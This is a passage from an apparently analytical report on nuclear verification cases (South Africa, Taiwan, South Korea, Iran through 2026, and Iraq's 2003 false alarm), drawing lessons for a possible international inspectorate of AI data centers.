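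The inspectors also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced. A state that hid both some of the feed and the product made from it could still show a balanced account, but it would also have to explain what the plant had been doing during the time it took to make that product.

Shutdowns were important to this calculation. In 1979 the plant switched from French to South African uranium gas, and contaminants blocked the holes. Kelley writes that the problem took more than a year to fix. A government hiding bomb material might invent such a breakdown, so the inspectors also examined records from the idle periods. They went through many thousands of operating records and received copies of several thousand, along with some originals and technical reports on the chemical losses. Forging that many records consistently would have been hard.

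The inspectors could also compare the AEC's records with Armscor's, because the AEC had supplied uranium to Armscor and later taken it back. An audit indicated that Armscor had returned all the highly enriched uranium. No comparable records existed for the natural and depleted uranium used in experiments, because staff had treated it as ordinary metal.

In September 1993 the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's balance was consistent and that the plant could have made the declared amount of highly enriched uranium. Its report does not give the size of the remaining difference, which the agency accepted because it was within the normal uncertainty of old operating and accounting records. The agency also had no information suggesting an undeclared facility, and South Africa had let inspectors into every place they asked to see.

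That access probably mattered as much as the calculations, since the balance would have been uncertain even if no record had been falsified. In North Korea, which supplied few operating records and refused access to the suspected waste sites, a discrepancy led to a crisis.

The reactor fuel plant had lower priority, and its balance took longer to settle. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) says that the IAEA had officially verified the correctness of the initial declaration by 1995. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) described the work in the agency's magazine that year. Assurance about completeness took much longer. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that South Africa first received full annual assurance in the IAEA's statement for 2010, eight years after adopting an Additional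 Protocol.

In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic that looked like a nuclear explosion, and many people suspected South Africa. The enrichment records suggested that South Africa probably did not have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb at the time. The official American position is still that the flash was not a nuclear explosion, although Kelley thinks Israel conducted a test.

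### Checking the bombs

After de Klerk admitted to the arsenal, the IAEA also had to verify that the bombs no longer existed. Inspectors interviewed the main participants and compared the identification numbers on surviving parts with the logbooks for each weapon. They had no records of the dismantling of the first device's non-nuclear parts or of the experimental models.

Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only IAEA employee with the clearance to examine the bomb designs. The agency's staff are not supposed to learn such designs through their work, so his summary for the director general left out the details. His part of the investigation took about 30 working days in the field. The IAEA later lost most of the daily records of the visits, and a clerk destroyed some that had turned up in 2008. Kelley's memory is therefore an important source for what happened, but outsiders have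 few ways to check it.

Kelley's account differs from the official one on at least one point: why South Africa completed a prototype bomb in 1982 but no usable model until 1987 at the earliest. The IAEA attributes the delay largely to rigorous safety and security testing, while Kelley says that a military exercise had revealed a serious safety defect in the design. The reason for the delay matters in accounting for the uranium because the plant kept producing during those years, and inspectors needed to know why the additional uranium had gone into storage and not into bombs.

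South Africa cooperated well from early on. It gave inspectors a standing invitation to visit any location connected with the program and let them request others case by case, but it ruled out two subjects in advance. Inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers, because South Africa had been under sanctions and the findings could have led to prosecutions of people and companies still in the country. They also could not ask about the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the bombs. Kelley considers the restrictions reasonable and says they did not prevent a successful result.

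De Klerk denied any nuclear collaboration with a foreign government, according to South African History Online. But under the first exception inspectors could not ask about suppliers, so they were poorly placed to test his denial. In 1993 the Circle factory was making magnets of a kind used in centrifuges, and Kelley thinks this work may have helped the Khan network. Inspectors could complete their task of confirming that South Africa's own bombs were gone and still miss sales of nuclear technology to others.

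Some officials also kept up an old cover story. In the late 1980s Armscor had reopened the Kalahari site and put a shed over the deeper shaft. When inspectors first visited in 1993, their hosts told them that the shed was a garage, and a stand for draining engine oil covered the shaft. The inspectors found the shaft anyway. Rodents and birds had crossed its concrete cap while the concrete was wet, and photographs of their tracks served as an improvised seal, since nobody could have replaced the cap without changing the pattern. In July 1993 workers filled both shafts with sand and reinforced concrete plugs while inspectors watched. The agreed standard was that reopening the shafts should be harder or more expensive than drilling new ones.

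Destroying sensitive evidence kept others from using it, but also limited what inspectors could check later. The IAEA recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining design drawings and keep its archive for only three more months in case questions came up. Kelley's first lesson from South Africa is to analyze evidence thoroughly before destroying it. The country could still make a convincing case about its uranium because it had kept the enrichment plant's operating records.

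*Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* notes that only the nuclear program's dismantlement was internationally verified.

### Why Taiwan had to stop twice

Taiwan became interested in nuclear weapons after China's first test in October 1964. It joined the NPT in 1970, but its nuclear research institute had close links to the military. Canada supplied the institute with a 40-megawatt heavy-water reactor, which started up in 1973. India used plutonium from a similar Canadian reactor in its 1974 test. By the formula Albright used for Yongbyon, Taiwan's reactor could have made about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year at 80 percent output, a little more than one significant quantity.

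Taiwan also needed a way to extract the plutonium. The United States blocked Taiwan's attempt to buy a reprocessing plant from West Germany in 1973, and the institute built a small laboratory instead. By 1976 the United States suspected that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing used fuel. Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons, protection from China and fuel for its power reactors, so it could hardly ignore American demands. In September 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not reprocess used fuel. The next year American experts examined the institute, and the United States made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and suspend operation of the reactor.

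But Taiwan later restarted the reactor and kept the institute and its trained staff. It also had a stronger motive for a bomb after the United States recognized Beijing in 1979 and ended its defense treaty with Taiwan a year later. The 1976 promise had ruled out reprocessing, the step Taiwan still lacked, but left it able to try again.

During the 1980s the institute's scientists simulated nuclear explosions on computers. By 1987 the institute was also building hot cells, shielded rooms in which it could have separated plutonium. Safeguards inspectors count nuclear material, so they could have learned little about the simulations from their measurements.

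Chang Hsien-yi, a military officer and the institute's deputy director, was passing information to the CIA. Published accounts differ by more than a decade on when the agency recruited him. In January 1988 the CIA brought him and his family to the United States. Chiang, by then president, died the same month, and American officials pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the program. Taiwan stopped work on the hot cells and shut down the reactor for good. The New York Times reported the shutdown that March.

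Unlike the Soviet defectors, Chang had reported from inside while the program was running, so his information was current and his superiors did not know to change their plans. Removing him ended that reporting. The second settlement depended less on an inside source because it closed the reactor, and outsiders can see whether a large reactor is running. Without the reactor, Taiwan had no obvious source of plutonium for weapons, and the settlement has held.

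### South Korea's French plant and its later experiments

President Park Chung-hee began a weapons program in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing one of its two army divisions from South Korea. South Korea revealed the program by openly arranging to buy a reprocessing plant from France. It had not yet finished its first nuclear power station, so it had no used power-reactor fuel to reprocess.

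India's 1974 test had made American officials pay closer attention to such purchases. By early 1975 they had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of a weapons program. The United States threatened to withhold financing for power reactors and warned that the alliance could suffer. South Korea canceled the French plant in January 1976. The first lead came within about four years of the program's start, and American pressure stopped the purchase before construction began.

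Even after the purchase was stopped, some South Korean scientists carried out a plutonium experiment in 1982 at a research reactor in Seoul that was under IAEA safeguards. They irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, dissolved it and tried to separate the plutonium. South Korea reported that the uranium assembly was still in the reactor at the end of May, although the scientists had already dissolved it. The next year it told the IAEA that it had discarded the assembly without irradiating it.

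The first lead came in November 1997, when a laboratory found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in swipes from the site. Routine sampling of this kind was new, so the agency treated the result cautiously and did not raise it with South Korea until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. A second set of samples confirmed the result in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment in March 2004, 22 years after it took place.

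South Korea disclosed its uranium enrichment itself, after its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. The IAEA had asked in December 2002 and April 2003 to visit a laser research center in Daejeon, and South Korea had refused both times. Inspectors visited in March 2004 but could not take swipe samples, and their hosts still said that the laser enrichment research had used no nuclear material. On 23 August, in its first declaration under the protocol, South Korea reported that scientists there had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The public learned of the experiments the next month.

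The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) gives the quantities:

| Activity | Amount | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium experiment, 1981-82 | About 0.7 grams of plutonium in the irradiated uranium, with less than 40 milligrams expected in the recovered solution | Environmental samples |
| Uranium metal production, 1980s | About 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal | Inspections after the August declaration |
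| Laser enrichment, 2000 | About 200 milligrams, enriched to 10.2 percent on average and up to 77 percent | South Korea's declaration under the protocol |
| Chemical enrichment, 1979-81 | A very small amount, enriched to only 0.72 percent | An inquiry based on public information |

The laser-enriched uranium contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity. The protocol led to the disclosure of this enrichment, but inspectors had already found the plutonium traces under ordinary safeguards, and they also uncovered some of the metal production that the August declaration had left out.

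South Korea said its scientists had acted without the government's knowledge or authorization. The head of the research institute had approved the laser experiments, which involved about 14 scientists. Stratfor's *South Korea's Nuclear Experiments* (2004) cites an IAEA source who said some colleagues saw the experiments as evidence that the 1970s program had never ended. One unnamed source is weak support for that claim, and the experiments were too small to show whether they were part of a government weapons program or unauthorized research. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, most analysts had expected South Korea to follow safeguards strictly because its civilian nuclear industry benefited from a clean reputation, an assumption the experiments undermined.

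The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. *South Korea* (The Japan Times Weekly, 2004) called the criticism "relatively mild" and reported that delegates noted the country's cooperation. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) objects that Iran was treated much more harshly for similar violations, although South Korea had enriched some uranium to a much higher level. The inconsistency is a fair concern, since South Korea had also denied the work and refused visits. But lasers can reach high enrichment in a tiny sample, so the 77 percent figure alone is weak evidence that South Korea could make a bomb or meant to.

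### When a state is willing to open its records

The United States had the most leverage over Taiwan and South Korea, which both relied on it for their defense. It used that leverage to stop the purchase of plants and later to close Taiwan's reactor, but it obtained promises faster than reliable information. South Africa was harder to pressure. The United States had already imposed sanctions and cut off fuel for its research reactor, and South African officials told the IAEA team that such measures had pushed their country toward greater independence.

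Later cooperation also helped inspectors less where records were missing. South Korea eventually let inspectors interview scientists, take samples and seal equipment. But it said that no operating records survived from the plutonium experiment, and it had dismantled its uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the IAEA could not confirm how much metal the laboratories had made. South Africa had a much larger program but could document its enrichment plant's output in detail. An AI agreement could require data centers to preserve their operating logs from the start, so that a later government willing to explain past work would have the evidence.

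South Africa's willingness to cooperate is harder to reproduce. The government had already given up its bombs and closed the enrichment plant, so it gave up little military advantage by being open. It also expected to hand over power soon and wanted outside confirmation that the weapons were gone. A government that still wants a bomb has reason to withhold its operating records, because inspectors could use them to decide where to look. Kelley warns against treating success in South Africa as proof that the IAEA could do the same elsewhere.

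South Africa's behavior supports his warning. Even after dismantling the weapons, it concealed their history from the IAEA for about a year and a half while inspectors examined its uranium. It gave them much fuller access only after de Klerk decided to acknowledge the program publicly.

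## Several channels together: Iran since 2002

South Africa opened its records after it gave up its bombs. Iran has never admitted to a weapons program, so outsiders have had to reconstruct one from dissidents' claims, satellite images, swipe samples and stolen documents. These channels have exposed much of what Iran did before 2003. They are less useful for following what it is doing now, and in November 2026 the IAEA did not know where Iran's most highly enriched uranium was.

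### Natanz and Kalaye Electric

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites at a press conference in Washington. One of them, near Natanz, was a centrifuge plant under construction, but the group described it as a factory for reactor fuel. Its source evidently knew the site's location better than its purpose. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, David Albright's research group, published commercial satellite images of large underground halls Iran was building there and identified the site as an enrichment plant.

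The dissidents who made Natanz public probably did not discover it themselves. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, argued in 2006 that American intelligence had been tracking the site before the press conference. Some journalists have reported that Israel gave the group the information, while the group says it came from its own sources in Iran. If a government did pass the information on, that government exposed the plant without revealing how it knew.

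Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw a pilot plant with more than a hundred centrifuges installed, and the shell of a plant meant to hold over 50,000. Building the plants in secret had not necessarily broken Iran's safeguards agreement, because the arrangements then in force required Iran to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. Iran later told inspectors that it had begun its centrifuge program in 1985, 17 years before the public heard of Natanz.

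The clearer violation was at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that the dissidents had named as a front company for Natanz. Iran said the workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never tested a centrifuge with uranium. It let inspectors into part of the premises in March 2003 and the rest in May, but did not let them take swipe samples until August. By then it had renovated the building extensively. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched, that matched nothing Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002.

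Iran said the highly enriched uranium particles came from secondhand parts it got from the Khan network. The IAEA compared the particles with samples from Pakistani equipment and concluded in 2005 that the evidence, on balance, supported this explanation for most of them. The swipes had proved that Iran lied about testing centrifuges, but the comparison largely removed the suspicion that it had made bomb-grade uranium.

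### Lavisan-Shian and Fordow

In May 2003, the dissidents named Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of the nuclear weapons program in Tehran, but described it as a center for biological weapons. Iran demolished the buildings and cleared the site in late 2003 and early 2004. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, recall that the IAEA used their institute's satellite images of the demolition to request access. Inspectors visited in June 2004, but Iran had cleared the site too thoroughly for sampling to determine what the buildings had been used for, and it would not show inspectors the rubble it had removed.

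Iran said that the city of Tehran had taken the land for a road. Inspectors could not disprove this from the images, since a demolition looks much the same from above whatever the reason. They had no good account of the work at Lavisan-Shian until they obtained Iranian documents 14 years later.

Iran built its next enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. According to Albright and his co-authors, it began as part of the weapons program and continued in secret after the main program stopped in 2003. Western intelligence services found it several years later and watched it for some time before disclosing it, because a tunnel in a mountain has many possible uses and they wanted to be sure this one was for centrifuges.

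On 21 September 2009 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. American officials believed that Iran had learned the plant was no longer secret. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the plant's existence. Inspectors arrived in October and found room for about 3,000 centrifuges, none of which had been installed. That was too few to fuel a power reactor quickly enough to be useful, but enough to enrich roughly enough uranium for one bomb a year. Iran said that it wanted a backup in case someone attacked Natanz.

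The Fordow disclosure worked better than the one about Syria's reactor at Al Kibar. The governments with the intelligence gave it to the IAEA while Fordow was still standing, and the plant came under safeguards before it enriched any uranium. But Iran kept the plant and later used it to make highly enriched uranium.

### The archive from the Tehran warehouse

On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had broken into a Tehran warehouse and taken part of an archive on Iran's nuclear weapons work. They took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on compact discs, roughly a fifth of the archive according to Israeli officials. Six researchers from Harvard's Belfer Center went to Israel in January 2019 to see a selection of the material, and *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) presents their conclusions.

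The papers mostly cover 1999 to 2003 and a program called Project Amad. Its approved and budgeted plan was to make five 10-kiloton bombs and carry out an underground test. According to one document, a committee approved the decision, and its members at the time included President Mohammad Khatami and Hassan Rouhani, who later became president. When the government ordered a halt in late 2003, scientists had completed a bomb design and were preparing to manufacture it, but hardly any centrifuges were running to supply the uranium.

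After the order, the program's leaders decided in a series of meetings to continue the research they still needed. They divided it into work they could do openly under a civilian pretext, such as measuring neutrons, and work they would have to hide because it had no plausible civilian purpose.

In 2015, after twelve years of investigation, the IAEA concluded that Iran's weapons work "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of some relevant skills. Arnold and colleagues call that assessment incorrect. Intelligence services had penetrated the program deeply, but they also missed parts of it. At the Parchin military complex, Iran had dug a large tunnel where it planned to cast and machine uranium parts for bombs. Israel and the United States both knew of the tunnel, but neither recognized it as nuclear. Iran had not yet installed the equipment, so little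 distinguished it from any other military tunnel.

Iran's engineers also practiced casting and machining bomb parts with tungsten, another very dense metal, apparently to avoid leaving uranium traces that sampling could detect. Israeli officials said the files contained evidence that Iran had penetrated the IAEA and sometimes knew in advance which questions inspectors would ask and which sites they would ask to visit.

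### How far the papers can be trusted

Iran called the archive a fabrication. Its mission to the United Nations said the idea of leaving sensitive files in "some random warehouse in Tehran" was "laughably absurd". The objection is reasonable to raise, because Israel had strong motives to discredit Iran and in 2018 was urging the United States to leave the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment.

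The Harvard group could not authenticate the papers itself because it had no forgery specialists and nobody who read Persian, and it saw only what its hosts chose to show. It also could not rule out that other parts of the archive contained innocent explanations. It judged the archive genuine because the material was extensive, detailed and consistent with so much already on the public record. This is decent evidence, though a careful forger would also have used the public record.

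Israel gave complete copies to the United States, Britain, France and the IAEA, which could check them against their own information. The IAEA waited months for its full set because only staff from nuclear-armed states who had suitable clearances were allowed to see the weapon designs. Unlike the Harvard group, the IAEA had the right to ask Iran for access to places that appeared in the documents. If the documents were false, there would be no reason for those places to contain uranium.

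In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors visited three undeclared sites. Varamin, according to the IAEA, had been a secret pilot plant for converting uranium into the forms needed for enrichment and metalworking. Marivan, which the IAEA had already named in its 2015 assessment, had been a test range for explosives. The third site, Turquzabad, was an open-air warehouse in Tehran. Netanyahu had named it in September 2018 and said it held equipment from the weapons program. The Harvard group saw no documents about it, so the lead may have come from another Israeli source. Satellite images showed Iran emptying the warehouse in the months after Netanyahu announced the seizure of the archive, perhaps because it feared that Israel knew about the warehouse as well as the archive.

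Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at all three sites. Iran had cleaned up Varamin in 2004 and largely emptied Turquzabad before the inspectors came. It razed part of the Marivan site after the IAEA first asked to visit. The inspectors could not enter the control bunker there in August 2020, and Iran later demolished it.

The sites differ in which channel came first:

| Site | Work began | First lead | Confirmation | Public exposure |
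|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz (enrichment) | About 2000 | Probably intelligence services, before August 2002 | IAEA visit, February 2003 | Dissidents, August 2002 |
| Kalaye Electric (centrifuge tests) | 1999, for tests with uranium | Dissidents, August 2002 | Swipes in August 2003 and Iran's admission in October | IAEA reports, 2003 |
| Lavisan-Shian (weapons research) | Before 1999 | Dissidents, May 2003, who called it a biological site | Documents, in the IAEA's assessment of May 2025 | Dissidents, May 2003 |
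| Fordow (enrichment) | By about 2003 | Intelligence services, several years later | IAEA visit, October 2009 | Western leaders, September 2009 |
| Varamin (uranium conversion) | 1997 | Seized archive, 2018 | Samples, 2020 | IAEA reports, from 2020 |
| Marivan (explosive tests) | By 2003 | Information that reached the IAEA by 2015 | Samples, 2020 | IAEA reports, by December 2015 |
| Turquzabad (storage) | 2009 | Israeli intelligence, by 2018 | Samples, 2019 | Netanyahu's speech, September 2018 |

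Routine inspection did not produce the first lead on any of these sites. But except at Lavisan-Shian, governments and dissidents depended on inspectors to support their claims with evidence that other countries would accept.

### The assessment of May 2025

In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a full account of the undeclared sites. The resulting report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), drew on all the safeguards information the agency had. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes its conclusion that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin, Marivan and possibly other places had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear program" that lasted until the early 2000s. The report also concluded that Iran had stored what was left of the program at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018.

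Albright and colleagues summarize the findings site by site. At Lavisan-Shian in 2003, scientists used natural uranium at least twice to make small neutron sources of a kind that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. At Marivan, they carried out four explosive tests with full-scale hemispheres but no nuclear material. Workers shipped equipment and material from Varamin in 13 containers sorted by contamination level, and marked five as essential.

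The uranium for the neutron sources came from about 10 kilograms of undeclared metal made at a declared Tehran laboratory. Iran had said it sent the metal to a plant at Isfahan. The IAEA could not determine whether the uranium was still missing, had been used up, or had been mixed into declared stocks. This was natural uranium, and far too little for a bomb, but the discrepancy mattered because it tied a safeguarded laboratory to sites Iran had never declared.

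In 2025, the IAEA also found no credible sign of an ongoing undeclared weapons program. Albright and his co-authors object to the word "structured" because it draws too sharp a line at 2003. They argue that work continued after that on a smaller scale and was better hidden. Documents in the archive support this for the years just after the halt, but few date from after 2006.

### Iran's objections

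Iran replied within days. The Permanent Mission of Iran to the IAEA, in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), denied that Iran had ever had undeclared nuclear material or activities. It said the IAEA had relied on fabricated documents and photographs from Israel, which attacked Iranian facilities, killed Iranian scientists and was itself outside the NPT. It also offered an innocent explanation for each site:

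- Varamin had extracted sodium sulphate until 2004, when the business stopped paying.
- Marivan had been a mine and later a place to destroy old munitions, and scrap collectors had knocked down its abandoned buildings.
- Turquzabad was a yard for scrap and ordinary goods, where a tenant had altered the ground before returning the property to its owner.

Some of these points are fair. The source was hostile, and Iran says that a single poor satellite image was the basis for tracing the containers from Varamin to Turquzabad. The findings about neutron sources and implosion tests also depend on documents, since a uranium particle can show that someone handled uranium but not that they were building a bomb. Outsiders have to trust the IAEA's judgment of those documents, which few people have seen.

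The uranium is harder for Iran to explain. Iran's mission said it had looked hard for the origin of the particles and that the most probable cause was sabotage, meaning someone had planted them. It promised further evidence. But the IAEA reported that particles at Turquzabad had the same signature as particles at the Tehran laboratory, so a saboteur would have needed Iranian material or a close copy. The saboteur would also have had to plant uranium at several places, including a remote test range, before inspectors arrived. Sabotage is possible, but the simpler explanation is that Iran kept contaminated equipment at these sites and did not clean the sites well enough.

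Iran also argued that the case was closed. In December 2015, after the agreement on limiting enrichment, the Board had voted to end its consideration of Iran's past weapons work. Arnold and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that the IAEA still had both a right and a duty after this decision to follow up new information suggesting that some nuclear material was outside safeguards.

The two sides accuse each other of stealing or misusing secrets. The assessment said Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. Iran called this slander. The IAEA has not published its evidence, but the charge resembles what Israeli officials had said about the archive.

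### The loss of access after June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that day, and the inspectors never reached the plant. The United States later joined the attacks, which ended on 24 June.

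The IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), describes how the agency then withdrew its inspectors for their safety and how Iran enacted a law on 2 July suspending cooperation. The most urgent question was the stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the IAEA estimated at 440.9 kilograms on the day the bombing began. That uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. It would need further enrichment for a standard weapon, but most of the enrichment work is already done. The IAEA aims to verify such material every month.

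In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Inspectors returned to facilities that had not been hit, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement and formally ended it in November, after the IAEA Board passed another resolution. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more attacks on nuclear sites.

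On 9 September 2026, the day it closed Syria's case, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the non-compliance finding concerned the old uranium traces, not the bombed plants. Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto any action by the council. The previous referral, in February 2006, led to sanctions that December, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

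In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. The agency lacked the evidence to do so, which does not mean that Iran has diverted anything. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent is still at one site.

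The Isfahan plant has gone uninspected for 17 months. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*, reports that the IAEA has not confirmed the plant's exact location and does not know its condition. Diplomats suspect that it is in a tunnel complex where Iran also stores enriched uranium. Satellite images show vehicles near the tunnels but not what the vehicles carry. The agency has asked Iran for "incremental steps" toward normal inspections, but Iran has not publicly accepted a timetable.

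### Whether inspection helps an attacker

Iran now defends its refusal partly on security grounds. In a February 2026 letter quoted by the IAEA (2026), it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under attack and the threat of further attacks. The underlying argument is that inspectors record where nuclear material is, how a building is laid out and what survived a strike, and that an enemy could use this information to choose its next targets.

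There is some evidence for it. Israel and the United States bombed facilities that Iran had declared and the IAEA had inspected for years. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the inspection body for Iraq, to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The IAEA does not always keep its secrets either. News agencies obtained its confidential report of November 2026 on the day it was dated. If Iran did obtain the agency's internal papers, other governments may have done so too. In November 2025 the Board asked for regular reports on the uranium stock, including its location, according to a text of the IAEA report that an Iranian news site published.

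In May 2025 two inspectors took pages of Fordow's design information to Vienna by mistake. The IAEA returned the pages, expressed regret and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran withdrew its approval of both inspectors. No public evidence connects the pages to the American strike on Fordow the following month.

Barring inspectors would not have hidden Iran's main sites, because its enemies could find them without inspections. Western intelligence discovered Fordow before Iran declared it, and very probably Natanz as well. Israeli agents entered a guarded secret site in Tehran and took part of the weapons archive. Iran's attackers also struck the Isfahan tunnels, which may contain an enrichment plant that no inspector had ever seen.

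The argument is stronger for the period since the bombing. The IAEA most needs to know which centrifuges still work and where the surviving uranium is, and an attacker would want the same information. On 13 June 2025 Iran wrote that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. The IAEA answered the same day that Iran must declare any transfer. If Iran had complied during the bombing, it would have had to write down where it was hiding its most valuable material.

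This is a better reason to restrict who sees the information than to withhold it altogether. In August 2025 the IAEA offered to adapt its inspection methods to Iran's security concerns, as long as the changes stayed within the safeguards agreement. Inspectors could, for instance, verify the quantity and enrichment of the uranium but leave its location out of reports to the Board. Iran's draft that month accepted case-by-case inspections at undamaged facilities and promised a report on the damaged ones within a month of an agreement, but Iran has never delivered that report.

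Secrecy also carries a military risk, because a government that cannot find out where 440.9 kilograms of uranium went may assume the worst and attack suspected stores. Inspectors could reduce that fear if they could count the uranium, but they could not promise that nobody would bomb it afterwards. Before an AI inspectorate began work, it would need to settle whether inspected sites could be protected from attack, since a register of a country's largest data centers would also help anyone planning to destroy them.

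## A false alarm: Iraq in 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies reported that Iraq had biological weapons, was making chemical weapons again and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded the following March, and the teams that searched the country afterwards found that all three claims were wrong. The main search team, the Iraq Survey Group, concluded that Iraq had given up its nuclear program in 1991 and had destroyed its biological weapons soon after the Gulf War. The group's 2004 findings are usually called the Duelfer report, after its head, Charles Duelfer.

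The American commission that studied the Libyan estimates also investigated this failure. Its 2005 chapter on Iraq, also called *Case Study*, traces the main evidence from its original sources to the president. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission told President Bush that U.S. intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had missed Iraq's large nuclear program before 1991, and they did not want Iraq to fool them again.

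### The aluminum tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes. They obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA decided that the tubes were rotors for centrifuges.

The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were more likely rocket casings. They were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good rotors. A centrifuge built from them would have had at most a quarter of the capacity of a prototype Iraq had built before the Gulf War. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, yet it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The tubes were also made of the same alloy and had the same dimensions as those in the 81-millimeter rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The State Department's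 intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Energy Department.

The CIA put more trust in the US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, which said the tubes were poorly suited to rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. In its 2004 investigation, the Senate Intelligence Committee called this a "serious lapse". In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story.

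The October estimate recorded the disagreement about the tubes. But the Energy Department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, citing other purchases and reports about African uranium. Only the State Department's bureau rejected the main conclusion.

Iraq's specifications for the tubes were unusually precise for a simple rocket. The Iraq Survey Group found that engineers had tightened them partly in the hope of making the rockets more accurate and partly to protect themselves from a demanding boss. It also found that Iraq was accepting cruder homemade tubes for the same rockets just before the war. The rocket explanation therefore left some questions open, but the group found no sign of a centrifuge designed to use the tubes.

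### The Niger letters

In late 2001 and early 2002 a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about a uranium deal between Iraq and Niger. One contained the purported text of an agreement for 500 tons. Vice President Dick Cheney asked for more information, and the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger in February 2002. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract and would have known if one existed. He also recalled that an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations" in 1999. He had taken this to mean uranium and let the subject drop.

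An Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the deal on 9 October 2002. That month, the State Department's intelligence bureau told other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents were genuine. CIA officers who received the documents did not keep copies or send them to headquarters, because the State Department already had them. The CIA's weapons analysts did not ask for copies until months later. In January 2003 they were still citing attempts to buy African uranium as evidence of a nuclear program, without mentioning the doubts. Nobody in the intelligence agencies asked President Bush to remove the uranium claim from his 28 January speech to Congress, in which he said that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

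The IAEA recognized the documents as forgeries as soon as it examined them. They had forged signatures and wrong official titles, and one referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The inspectors also compared them with genuine letters from Niger's government, according to the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The CIA withdrew its three reports in April 2003, after concluding that they were based on the forged documents. The FBI later found that the forgers had acted for money, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Iraq Nuclear Chronology* (2011).

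The IAEA itself pointed out that exposing the forgery did not prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium. The British government said it had other intelligence, and in 2004 Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence accepted that the government's claim that Iraq had sought uranium was well founded. But the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It found only one offer, from a Ugandan businessman, which Iraq had apparently turned down.

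### Curveball

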